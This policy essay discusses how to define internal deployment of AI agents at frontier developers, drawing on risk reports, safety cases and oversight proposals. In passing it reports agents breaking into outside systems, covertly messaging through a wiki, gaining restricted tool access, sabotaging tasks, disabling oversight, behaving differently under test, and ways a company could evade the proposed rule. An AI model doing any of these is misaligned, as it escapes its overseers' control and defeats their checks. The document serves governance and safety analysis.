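Anthropic's study of its own workforce appears to support the same view. In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) described human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce. It is also the source of the 80% waiting figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. If agents spend most of their time waiting for people, then people may seem to be closely involved in the agents' work.

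The figure is almost certainly a share of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, though press accounts don't entirely agree. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, and Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, both report it that way. So does Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary by a blogger on software failures, which notes that the agents spend more time waiting than working. But Fortune's description of the Quiroz-Gutierrez article calls it a share of session *delays*. The difference is large. If an agent lost ten minutes in every hour and people caused eight of them, people would account for 80% of the delays but only about 13% of the time.

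Hale specifies that the figure covers *interactive* sessions, which an employee directs. Anthropic also runs agents that no employee directs. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the two kinds of agent together overtook employees in hours worked in March 2026. By August, the interactive agents alone were working six times as many hours as employees. The 80% therefore comes from sessions that by definition involve a person, and it offers no evidence about the autonomous agents, which matter most to this dispute.

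An agent can also spend most of a session waiting for a person who supervises little of its work. If it works from five until eight in the evening and then waits until eight the next morning for an answer, it has spent 80% of the session waiting. The employee may need one minute to reply and may have seen none of the three hours of work. Anthropic's customer data also suggest that supervision can be light. People with long experience of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in over 40% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The 80% figure does show that many agents cannot get far without a person.

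It is unclear how long that will last. A company that wanted less waiting could let its agents continue without asking. Hochstein observes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to Anthropic's business. If it does, the company has a reason to remove the pauses that get people involved.

### Agents with no employee present

OpenAI's engineers have already removed themselves from one such process. When ChatGPT slowed down, an engineer used to look for the cause by hand, and later worked with Codex to find it. The team then wrote its method into reusable instructions, so an engineer only had to paste the alert into Codex and the findings into Slack. OpenAI says the engineers began to feel like a proxy between the alerts and the agent. They then built the Performance Factory, in which the alert itself opens a task and an agent begins to investigate. In just over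 three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600.

When engineers pasted alerts into a model, they were clearly using it. Later, the same kind of alert led to the same kind of investigation without anyone starting it. If internal deployment required a person to prompt the model, the work would have stopped counting as internal deployment when the agent gained independence. The broader understanding of "use" avoids this result, because engineers still define the workflow, write the agents' instructions and review each proposed fix, so it is fair to say that their team is using the model.

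The description of internal deployment as employees using a model fits even less well when agents start other agents. Suppose a researcher asks for a comparison of two filters, the agent decides it needs cleaner test data, and its sub-agent rewrites the script that produces the data for every team. The records trace the change to the researcher, who didn't choose it or know it would happen. The change wouldn't have happened without the researcher's request, but that is a weak basis for holding the researcher responsible.

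The access list is also less useful here, because sub-agents that share the researcher's credentials all appear under one authorised name. Giving each sub-agent its own identity would help, and OpenAI names "agent identity" among the measures it combines to run persistent agents. The company then has to keep an accurate, separate record of which person each identity is connected to, including for agents that keep running after their original task ends.

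Sometimes several people contribute to an agent's action, but none of them decided on it. For example, an agent might work in a Slack channel that three teams share. The infrastructure team set it up, the data team gave it access to stored datasets, and months ago somebody added a standing instruction to delete duplicates. A researcher asks it to free some space, and it deletes a dataset that a fourth team needed. The researcher didn't know about the standing instruction, and whoever wrote it didn't know that the agent would later be able to delete datasets.

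An employee may also be formally accountable for thousands of pages of an agent's output while knowing very little about what they contain. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. Employees cope by building tools to monitor the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on this and similar "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Since employees do this work in Claude sessions too, they presumably learn some of what they know about their agents through Claude.

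Defenders of the employee-use view can reasonably reply to much of this that a team can be responsible for an agent even when no user is present. Companies already hold the team that runs a database responsible if it fails at night, even if everyone was at home. A developer could refuse to start any agent without a registered owner and have every sub-agent inherit the owner of the agent that started it. It could require one of the three teams in the Slack channel to take responsibility for the shared agent. Nobody would need to read all the output, provided the owners had arranged suitable checks and could explain them. A developer also need not find an agent's owner to stop it. OpenAI built the Control Room into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it works without relying on individual research jobs.

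However, ownership records go out of date, and employees at these companies often change teams. Anthropic's longer-serving employees were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. After a few such moves, the team listed as an agent's owner may include no one who has read its instructions. A developer can correct this with regular reviews, as it would for any neglected software.

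A company can keep good records and still not know when a new safety check is due. Suppose a team registers an agent in May that can read the training code and suggest changes. In July the team lets it merge small changes by itself, and in September it lets the agent start an unlimited number of copies. The same team owns the agent throughout, and the same employees are on the access list. By September a mistake could reach the next model before anyone at the company had looked at it, but under the employee-use view nothing since May would count as a new deployment.

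## Internal deployment defined by permissions and autonomy

Between May and September, that agent gained the power to merge code and to start any number of copies of itself, while its owner and users stayed the same. On the permissions-and-autonomy view, a definition of internal deployment should track those gains. A company internally deploys a system once the system can change things that matter without a person's approval, and a large enough increase in its permissions or autonomy counts as a new deployment.

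The works that led to this view mostly use permissions and autonomy for purposes other than defining internal deployment, such as deciding when to audit a system, judging how dangerous it is, or reporting how much of a company's research it does. A definition must determine whether a duty applies, so it needs sharper limits than a list of risk factors.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research. To work out what auditors should examine to prevent catastrophic accidents, they started from the harm and worked backwards. A system's effects on the world depend on how it behaves, which in turn depends on its capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and the affordances available to it.

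They distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any imaginable set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to gain others. For example, a model that cannot add six-digit numbers itself but can browse the web could find an online calculator and use it to get the answer.

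An agent working inside an AI company might write excellent code but have read-only access to the training repository. It has the absolute capability to change the training code, because it has the skill, but not the contextual capability, because it lacks write access. If it can message an engineer who merges its suggestions without reading them, it has the contextual capability too.

In this framework, a system needs more auditing as its absolute capabilities or its affordances increase. A model that has passed its tests may need more auditing once it is connected to the internet, even though its weights are the same. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing any proposed change in affordances, including new tools, weaker guardrails and wider distribution. One guardrail they suggest would require advanced agents to ask a person before going online, spending money, starting new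 instances or running code. Coding agents now run code routinely, and many start sub-agents without asking.

External release is one such change, because it lets a model interact with many more people and systems. The line between training and deployment matters for risk only because "it reflects, albeit imperfectly, the affordances available to a system". A model that trains on fixed text can affect almost nothing outside the training run, but one that learns by acting in an environment may have dangerous affordances before training ends. OpenAI had to stop a training run for this reason in September 2026, after a wrong setting gave the model limited internet access.

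Sharkey and colleagues offer the best theoretical support for the permissions-and-autonomy view, but they keep the ordinary meaning of "deployment". They propose an audit whenever a system's affordances change, whether or not anyone would call the change a deployment. They also emphasise safety over cost and political viability, so their paper doesn't show that auditing every change would be practical, and it almost certainly wouldn't be for a company with tens of thousands of agents.

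Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) later separated permissions from affordances in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They use "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They focus on three factors in a system's surroundings, namely its deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances and its permissions, because researchers still understand too little about how its capabilities and propensities contribute to the danger. They list AI R&D as a possible high-stakes context, alongside military uses and critical national infrastructure.

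One proposal is for a company to ask whether a task needs a given affordance, consider every action the affordance would make possible, and then use permissions to rule out as many of the harmful ones as possible. This follows the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that tests a filter for training data needs to read some data and launch two small training jobs, but it doesn't need to be able to delete the data. The company also has to weigh what it gains from giving an agent more autonomy, with less human oversight, against the added risk.

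These are risk factors for a system that a company has already decided to deploy, but they also show a mistake to avoid when defining internal deployment. An agent may use an affordance without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. If a law counted only what a company had authorised, an agent restricted only by a written instruction would look harmless. A definition therefore needs to count what the agent's credentials and network connections make possible.

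### The Code of Practice and OpenAI's clause

Parts of this idea already appear in documents that developers follow. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists sources of systemic risk for developers to consider. Besides a model's capabilities and propensities, the list includes its access to tools, other AI models and computing power. It also includes the level of human oversight, and gives the model's degree of autonomy as an example.

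Developers that sign the Code commit to assessing risk throughout a model's lifecycle, with lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose. They can tie a trigger point to a date, an amount of training or a change in affordances. Signatories could therefore differ on whether giving an agent merge rights calls for a new evaluation. The Code treats permissions and autonomy as sources of risk and possible reasons to re-evaluate a model, but it leaves open whether an agent that has them counts as deployed. The EU AI Act determines which models the duties cover.

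OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a definition because it specifies which systems must go through the company's safety process. The April 2025 version covered any agentic system that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, including significant agents deployed only internally. More than a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had therefore accepted that an agent with no outside users might need the full process.

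However, that clause depends on how capable the agent is. An agent built on last year's model could gain control of the company's safety tests without advancing the frontier. The framework also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if those changes made earlier reports on the model no longer applicable. A cautious safety team could treat new access to the training code as such a change, but the wording leaves that to the team's judgment. OpenAI also didn't define a "significant" agent.

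### Agents as insiders

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes AI systems that conduct research inside developers as already a security problem. These systems have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised one could subtly influence the development of future models, so an agent can be dangerous even if it has no aims of its own.

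According to Pistillo and colleagues, the RAND paper treats an agent's autonomy level as one of the factors that determine how much oversight it needs. A company could follow this guidance without ever deciding whether the agent was deployed. Sarma and colleagues note that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so the most autonomous kind of research agent is still a prospect.

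*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum for the US government, takes the comparison with employees further. It reduces insider risk to two elements: an insider has authorised access to information, networks or other resources, and then does something that can damage national security, on purpose or by mistake. It covers AI inside government agencies and their contractors, where models now run on classified military networks.

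One of its human examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer with legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's fibre-optic network, who denied others control over parts of it. The city knew who he was and which department he worked for, but the danger came from his ability to lock everyone else out. Similarly, a list of the employees who may use an agent is of limited use for judging how much damage the agent could do.

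Most American insider rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. The employee-use view has a similar weakness because it depends on linking each agent to an employee. The memorandum recommends testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and withdrawing their access if they show disqualifying behaviour. It also recommends continuing to check a model's reliability after purchase instead of judging it only once.

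In laboratory tests, models have sabotaged tasks, covertly gained access to restricted tools and tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in such tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use, but they still call the risk from AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. That overstates the similarity. A disloyal employee usually acts alone or has to recruit help, whereas an agent can run as thousands of instances of the same model, and a flaw in one is probably present in all of them. Checks on a person's debts or foreign contacts also have no obvious equivalent for a model. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), an earlier paper on the same comparison, argues more cautiously that methods for countering human insiders may help with AI, despite profound differences in how humans and AI work.

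Comparing agents to insiders supports assessing an agent when its access changes. But "insider" is a category of risk, so a company could apply all of these safeguards and still deny that it had deployed anything. The comparison also leaves out how many agents there are, and numbers matter much more for agents than for employees.

### Autonomy on one axis, access on the other

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo and colleagues combine permissions and autonomy in a diagram. The horizontal axis shows how automated AI R&D work is, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, they complete most of it from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve. Rating a company's work on this scale is a separate difficulty.

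The vertical axis, affordances and permissions, covers the computing power, training runs and evaluation suites (collections of tests) that agents can act on without human approval. It applies to a single agent or to a group of agents able to coordinate. Pistillo and colleagues place the most severe risk of losing control at the top right, where both autonomy and access are high, and think frontier developers are moving quickly towards that corner.

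They compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with the automated researcher that developers hope to build. The chip agent works on kernels, small programs that tell a chip how to do operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. If someone asks for a faster kernel in the evening, the agent might write hundreds of versions overnight, time each one, check that its results match the old kernel's, and keep the fastest. It may be highly autonomous, since nobody approves the individual attempts. But its decisions affect only how efficiently models run, so it belongs near the bottom right of the diagram.

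The automated researcher could design a new model architecture and try to improve the alignment of the company's next model. It would affect how the company both trains and tests that model. Pistillo and colleagues fear that an agent with unintended aims could exploit this access. The researcher would have the same automation level as the chip agent and sit near the top of the diagram. AI systems already do parts of this job. *Technical primer*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, describes projects in which AI systems come up with ideas and try them out, though people still decide what to pursue.

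The example is persuasive, but it classifies agents by their tasks, which can be a poor guide to what they can access. If the chip agent can put its new kernel directly into the code that every training run uses, a small numerical error could affect the next model. If it runs on a researcher's credentials, it may also be able to edit the evaluation suite, although nobody asked it to. The same agent could therefore rank low or high on the vertical axis, depending on how the company set up its account.

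The axes also overlap. The vertical axis counts only what agents can use *without human approval*, and needing less approval is part of autonomy. If a company stopped approving each training run, its agents could move higher on both axes. This overlap matters little in a diagram, but a legal rule with a threshold on each axis might count the same change twice.

The vertical axis is also hard to measure because it combines several kinds of access that have no common unit. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring computing power first, because AI progress depends so heavily on it. Computing power is a sensible indicator of how much research the agents could do by themselves, but a much weaker one of how much harm they could do, because adding a flaw to a data filter takes almost no computing power.

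Under the scheme that Pistillo and colleagues propose, companies would report both quantities so that governments could see how far agents set the direction of research. Their report doesn't use the scheme to define internal deployment, which it describes as a decision that a company might reserve for people. That assumes the company can already tell when an internal deployment is about to happen.

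Most of this thinking comes from Apollo Research, which published the 2024 framework, the *Playbook* and the Handoff report. Its staff also wrote most of the insider memorandum, so the agreement among these four documents isn't independent confirmation.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule illustrates how a definition could combine these ideas. No legislature or company has adopted it, and its numbers are arbitrary.

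A developer internally deploys an AI agent, or a group of coordinated agents, when it runs them inside the company and they meet at least two of these tests:

1. **Reach.** They can change the code, data or reward signals that train models, the tests that evaluate models, the systems that monitor agents, or another agent's permissions, or they can act on computers outside the company.
2. **Approval.** They can put such a change into effect, or work for more than an hour, without a person approving anything.
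3. **Number.** More than 100 coordinated instances can run at once.

The agents' reach includes whatever their credentials and connections allow, even if their instructions forbid it. The hour in the approval test counts only working time, so waiting all night for an answer doesn't make an agent autonomous. Instances are coordinated if they can share information in pursuit of a common goal, or if one starts or instructs the others.

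The developer must assess the risk from the agents before they first meet two of the three tests. It must reassess the risk before the agents gain another kind of access on the reach list, meet the third test, or increase tenfold in number.

A researcher's brief look at an unfinished model meets none of the tests. If the chip agent works alone in a sandbox, it meets only the approval test. An agent that can edit the evaluation suite but needs permission for every command meets only the reach test, so neither agent would count as internally deployed.

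The agent that gained new permissions between May and September shows what would lead to a new assessment. In the table, the agent gains one more permission in August.

| Month | Change | Tests met | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Reads training code and suggests changes, working overnight | Approval | No internal deployment |
| July | Merges small changes by itself | Reach, approval | Internal deployment, with a first assessment |
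| August | Gains write access to the evaluation suite | Reach, approval | Fresh assessment, because this is a new kind of access |
| September | Can start an unlimited number of copies | All three | Fresh assessment, because it now meets the number test |

In July, the assessors would want to know what damage a small change could do. They might plant flawed changes to see whether the automated checks catch them. In August, they would have to consider the two permissions together, because the agent could introduce a flaw into the training code and also weaken the test that would find it. The company could avoid this by letting only people change the evaluation suite. In September, the main concern would be whether monitors and reviewers could keep up. A cap of 100 copies would keep the agent below the number test.

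Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a famous mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equation. The rule would count such a group as an internal deployment even if it had no access to training code. The group would meet the number test, and also the approval test if it worked for over an hour without a person's approval. This seems reasonable, because 10,000 agents can try many ways out of a sandbox and nobody can follow what they are all doing. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need thousands of years to read what the agents generated.

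The employee-use view covers an employee who plans an attack by chatting with an unrestricted model, but none of this rule's three tests does. A company would still need a list of who may use such a model, and if a law contained only these tests, other provisions would have to address that danger.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious way around the rule is to split permissions. A developer could give some agents write access to the training code and others control of the evaluation suite, and run them in separate groups of 90. No group would have all the access or exceed the limit on the number of agents.

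The rule addresses this by assessing coordinated agents together, as Pistillo and colleagues do when they measure a group's access. But it is hard to tell which agents can coordinate. Two agents that work on the same code could leave each other messages in its comments. Agents also seem to have found channels that nobody intended for them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Fortune report that OpenAI's agents secretly used a German wiki as a message board. If every possible channel counted, all of a company's agents would form one group, and the number test would always apply.

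Splitting permissions can also make agents safer. Organisations often divide a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone, and the company in the example could do the same by giving the evaluation suite to a separate agent. This helps less if both agents are instances of one model, because they may share the same blind spots. A sensible version of the rule would treat agents as separate if the company could prove that it had blocked the main channels between them and that a person or a different model checked the combined result. Regulators would need enough technical skill to judge the proof.

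Another objection is that the rule would cover ordinary automation. Software companies have long used scripts that update thousands of files without human approval. Restricting the rule to agents excludes those scripts, but not an agent that does the same job. For example, an agent that corrects spelling in the comments of the training code and merges the corrections by itself would meet the reach and approval tests, though no one would call its work dangerous.

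This kind of work can't be cleanly separated from AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* observes that much AI research is essentially software engineering, and that its automation won't happen as a single event. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine development from true recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The rule concerns access and approval regardless of the work's purpose, so it doesn't depend on that distinction.

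The objection about the spelling agent is still fair. If its account lets it alter any line of the training code, the danger is real even though the task is trivial. The company could restrict the account so that the agent can change only comments, and the reach test would no longer apply. Where that isn't possible, the company could assess agents together if they have the same model, permissions and type of task. This would keep the number of assessments manageable, but it would also make it easier to miss an agent with badly written instructions.

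A third difficulty is that permissions change every day. An agent may have access to a dataset for only an hour. Any record quickly goes out of date, as in Kwon and Casper's example of a system that its developer adjusts daily after a single assessment. Nobody could review every change across 30,000 agents, and Hyperdimensional predicts that the effective workforces of frontier developers will reach the hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

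A company could instead assess the most access an agent could have under its current setup, then let permissions vary below that limit. Only raising the limit would require a new assessment. Similarly, companies give employees access by role without reviewing each file they open. A company might be tempted to request a very high limit at the start, but the principle of least privilege would help prevent this by requiring the company to explain why the agent's work needs each permission.

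A ceiling works only if agents stay below it. An agent might find credentials left in a file and gain access that the company never approved. Sharkey et al. and Stix et al. both warn that a highly capable system could also manipulate people into giving it more access. The company would therefore have to compare the access its agents use with the access it approved, and treat any excess as a reason to stop them and reassess.

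The objection that matters most to developers is that research would slow down. Pistillo and colleagues explain the problem with Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. As a company automates more of its research, each human check therefore adds proportionally more delay. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, eight for work that agents could do and two for human approval. If agents do their part ten times faster, the experiment takes 2.8 days, and human approval accounts for 71% of the time. Adding one day of review would lengthen the original experiment by 10% and the faster one by 36%.

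The rule limits this burden by requiring an assessment when agents gain access, not for each experiment, so a research team could run hundreds of experiments under one ceiling without waiting. But the approval test could still encourage cursory approvals. A company that wanted to stay outside the rule might have employees approve something every 59 minutes, and people who approve that often are unlikely to look closely. Approval can be weak even when people have time to think. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. The approval test should therefore count only decisions by someone who has the information and time to refuse.

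The rule would still cause some delay, which would most hurt a company that adopted it alone. Developers expect an early lead in automated research to compound, so a company that waited a week before giving its agents access to the training code might worry that a rival wouldn't wait. A statute covering every frontier developer would reduce that pressure, at least among companies within its jurisdiction.

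## Assessing risk without waiting for a deployment

A developer can postpone or avoid a release, an employee's first use of a model or the granting of a new permission. People who favor continuous assessment therefore conclude that safety duties shouldn't wait for any of these events. Agents can begin useful work with the first usable checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training. By the time a developer announces a deployment, earlier checkpoints may already have written code, filtered data or graded other models' answers.

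If no deployment triggers a developer's duties, they need another basis. Anthropic periodically assesses risk across the whole company. OpenAI requires evidence about a model while it is still in training. Apollo Research proposes that developers report how much of their research they have handed to agents.

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports assessing models continually. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The tests it had at the time would not have found these problems, no matter when it ran them before internal use.

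### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It assesses the overall risk from the company's activities, including models that run only inside the company, and covers safeguards as well as capabilities. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months. It also publishes a system card with each model it releases, but an unreleased model may never get one.

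The February report covers catastrophic risk from sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The section on sabotage, which is the most relevant to internal agents, lists eight ways a model could do lasting damage, such as poisoning the training data of later models, hiding backdoors in code, or setting up a "rogue internal deployment", in which agents keep running inside the company but outside its control. Anthropic's main model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, worked in settings "both with and without human operators", so the assessment doesn't depend on an employee being present.

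Anthropic's estimate of the risk of serious sabotage depends on how it uses its models. It would consider such sabotage very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex work and people reviewed and reworked their output, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Permissions and autonomy therefore matter even in an assessment that doesn't wait for a deployment.

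Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The *Risk Report* has a section on how it covers unreleased models, the most important of which was "Model 2". Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it trains but doesn't intend to release. Staff used it heavily for coding and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

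Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. The gap was larger on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Risk Report*. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on Model 2, so the public might not have learned that the model existed without the company-wide report.

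When Anthropic approved Model 2 for internal use, it did not find the model's alignment worse than that of Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. But the article also reports that Anthropic didn't run its full set of tests, because it had no plans to release the model. If so, a model used heavily on the company's own code received fewer tests than it would have before a release to customers. A report on the whole company can reveal this difference in testing but doesn't remove it.

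### What outside reviewers criticised

METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk as very low. METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

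METR accepted the rating because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests of the model. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. METR reviewed this section of the company's risk report too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, so it could have kept criticism of itself from the public. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

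Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed but thought its threat model was too narrow, saying it excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The February report had explicitly included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, so Anthropic seems to have narrowed its scope since then. That would be a serious omission for internal agents, because a careless change to a training script can damage the next model as badly as a deliberate one.

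He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem in time. In its cyber evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the misalignment section. The instance had access to much of the company's Slack, confidential documents and source code, and finished in 24 minutes, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Its review called the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed, but described one passage as more reassuring than the facts justified, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. The criticism was useful, but Anthropic had given its own model far more information than it gave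 the outside reviewers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Assessing all four companies over the same period makes them easier to compare than assessing each one around its own release dates, but METR published the results in May, two months after the period ended.

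### Safety cases during training

OpenAI now requires safety cases and evidence of alignment during training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given purpose and setting. Its writers divide the conclusion into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and state their assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge each part separately.

For example, a safety case for the training run that OpenAI stopped in September might have claimed that the model could not reach the internet. A reviewer could have asked for a test of the DNS settings, which turned out to be wrong. This kind of claim is fairly easy to check because it concerns the model's surroundings.

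Evidence of alignment is much harder to obtain. In the Handoff report, Pistillo and colleagues point out that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them. And a model in training changes constantly, so a good result on Monday's checkpoint may not hold for Friday's.

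Even so, a safety case during training has an advantage over a periodic report, because someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough for training to continue. But an argument about training doesn't show what the finished model may safely do once it has credentials, tools and thousands of running copies.

### Reporting what developers hand over to agents

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI R&D to agents, until no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of it. They divide it into work, review and decision-making.

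AI R&D work includes writing research code, filtering training data and supplying the reward signal in training. In one view, developers have almost finished handing this work over to agents. Anthropic estimates that in more than 90% of its AI R&D work, agents do at least large parts of the task (AL3 or higher).

Review includes monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. People now examine only a tiny share of agents' activity, usually after other agents have filtered it.

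Decision-making, which Pistillo and colleagues divide further into setting research directions and authorising major steps, is the least advanced part. In August, agents reached AL4, completing most of a task from a broad request, in 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the overall direction.

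Pistillo and colleagues consider handing decisions to agents the most dangerous part. A misaligned agent that chooses research directions could steer the company towards models that are harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste computing power. A reviewer might find a bad research direction harder to recognise than bad code, because a plausible strategy can be wrong for innocent reasons.

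They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to set up a task force to quickly write a reporting standard. Developers could report the information confidentially to government, publish it in the safety reports that laws already require, or both. Independent assessors would check the information.

A developer could test its review process by planting flaws in agents' work, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security runs a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

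The developer would also report how long people take to deal with a problem. When OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot in September, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. A larger incident could take much longer. At Anthropic's normal rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to review, although the company would presumably call in more people.

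For decision-making, developers would report automation levels for each type of task and agents' access to resources, along with a list of decisions reserved for people. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several candidates:

- approving an expensive training run or a large increase in the scale of experiments
- deploying a model internally or externally
- weakening the oversight of agents
- using a checkpoint as the basis for further development
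- shutting down agents or training runs

Developers have not said which of these decisions they would reserve for people no matter how capable agents became. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't specified which. Under the proposal, a developer would also have to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. To test whether people were exercising their own judgment, the developer would give them deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they rejected.

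The list may be the most useful part of the proposal. "Weakening the oversight of agents" is a specific act that someone can approve or refuse, even if people disagree about whether the agents are deployed.

### Proposals in California and Congress

On 16 November 2026, the California Government Operations Agency sent the governor *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report with recommendations for strengthening the state's AI safety laws. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it recommends requiring developers to report figures on automation levels similar to those Anthropic reports voluntarily. A developer would then have to disclose how much of its research is run by agents, even if it never released the models involved.

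SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how automated their research is. Requiring this would give legislators early warning, which they currently get only when a developer chooses to publish the figure, but it would not by itself limit automation. A company could report that agents led 26% of its research one year and 80% the next without breaking any rule.

US Representative George Whitesides announced a bipartisan bill on 29 August 2026 to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI by monitoring self-improving systems. Self-improvement can begin long before a release, so monitoring it is sensible. But a monitoring law needs a threshold as much as a deployment law does, because its reach depends on what "self-improving" means. A definition limited to systems that design their own successors without people would cover no system that developers have disclosed, while one that included any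 agent that makes training code run faster would cover much of the ordinary engineering at these companies.

Neither approach will work well if developers control the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. They call METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic the most extensive independent assessment so far, but most of the decisive evidence was missing from the public version. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was also dropped midway through the project.

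### Delay and averages

Periodic reports lag behind the systems they describe. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the period up to 15 July. If Anthropic had given its agents a dangerous new permission on 16 July, the change would have been left for the next report. With the maximum six months between reports, the public would first have read about it in February 2027. The delay also matters for models that reach customers. As the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, the August report's coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5.

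Safeguard failures are a problem in addition to delay. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of their alerts. The failure affected about 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges, according to Clubic.

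Anthropic had not yet discovered the problem when it published its February report, so more frequent reports would have repeated the mistake. After discovering it, Anthropic checked the exchanges and found no clearly worrying misuse, but raised its estimate of the risk.

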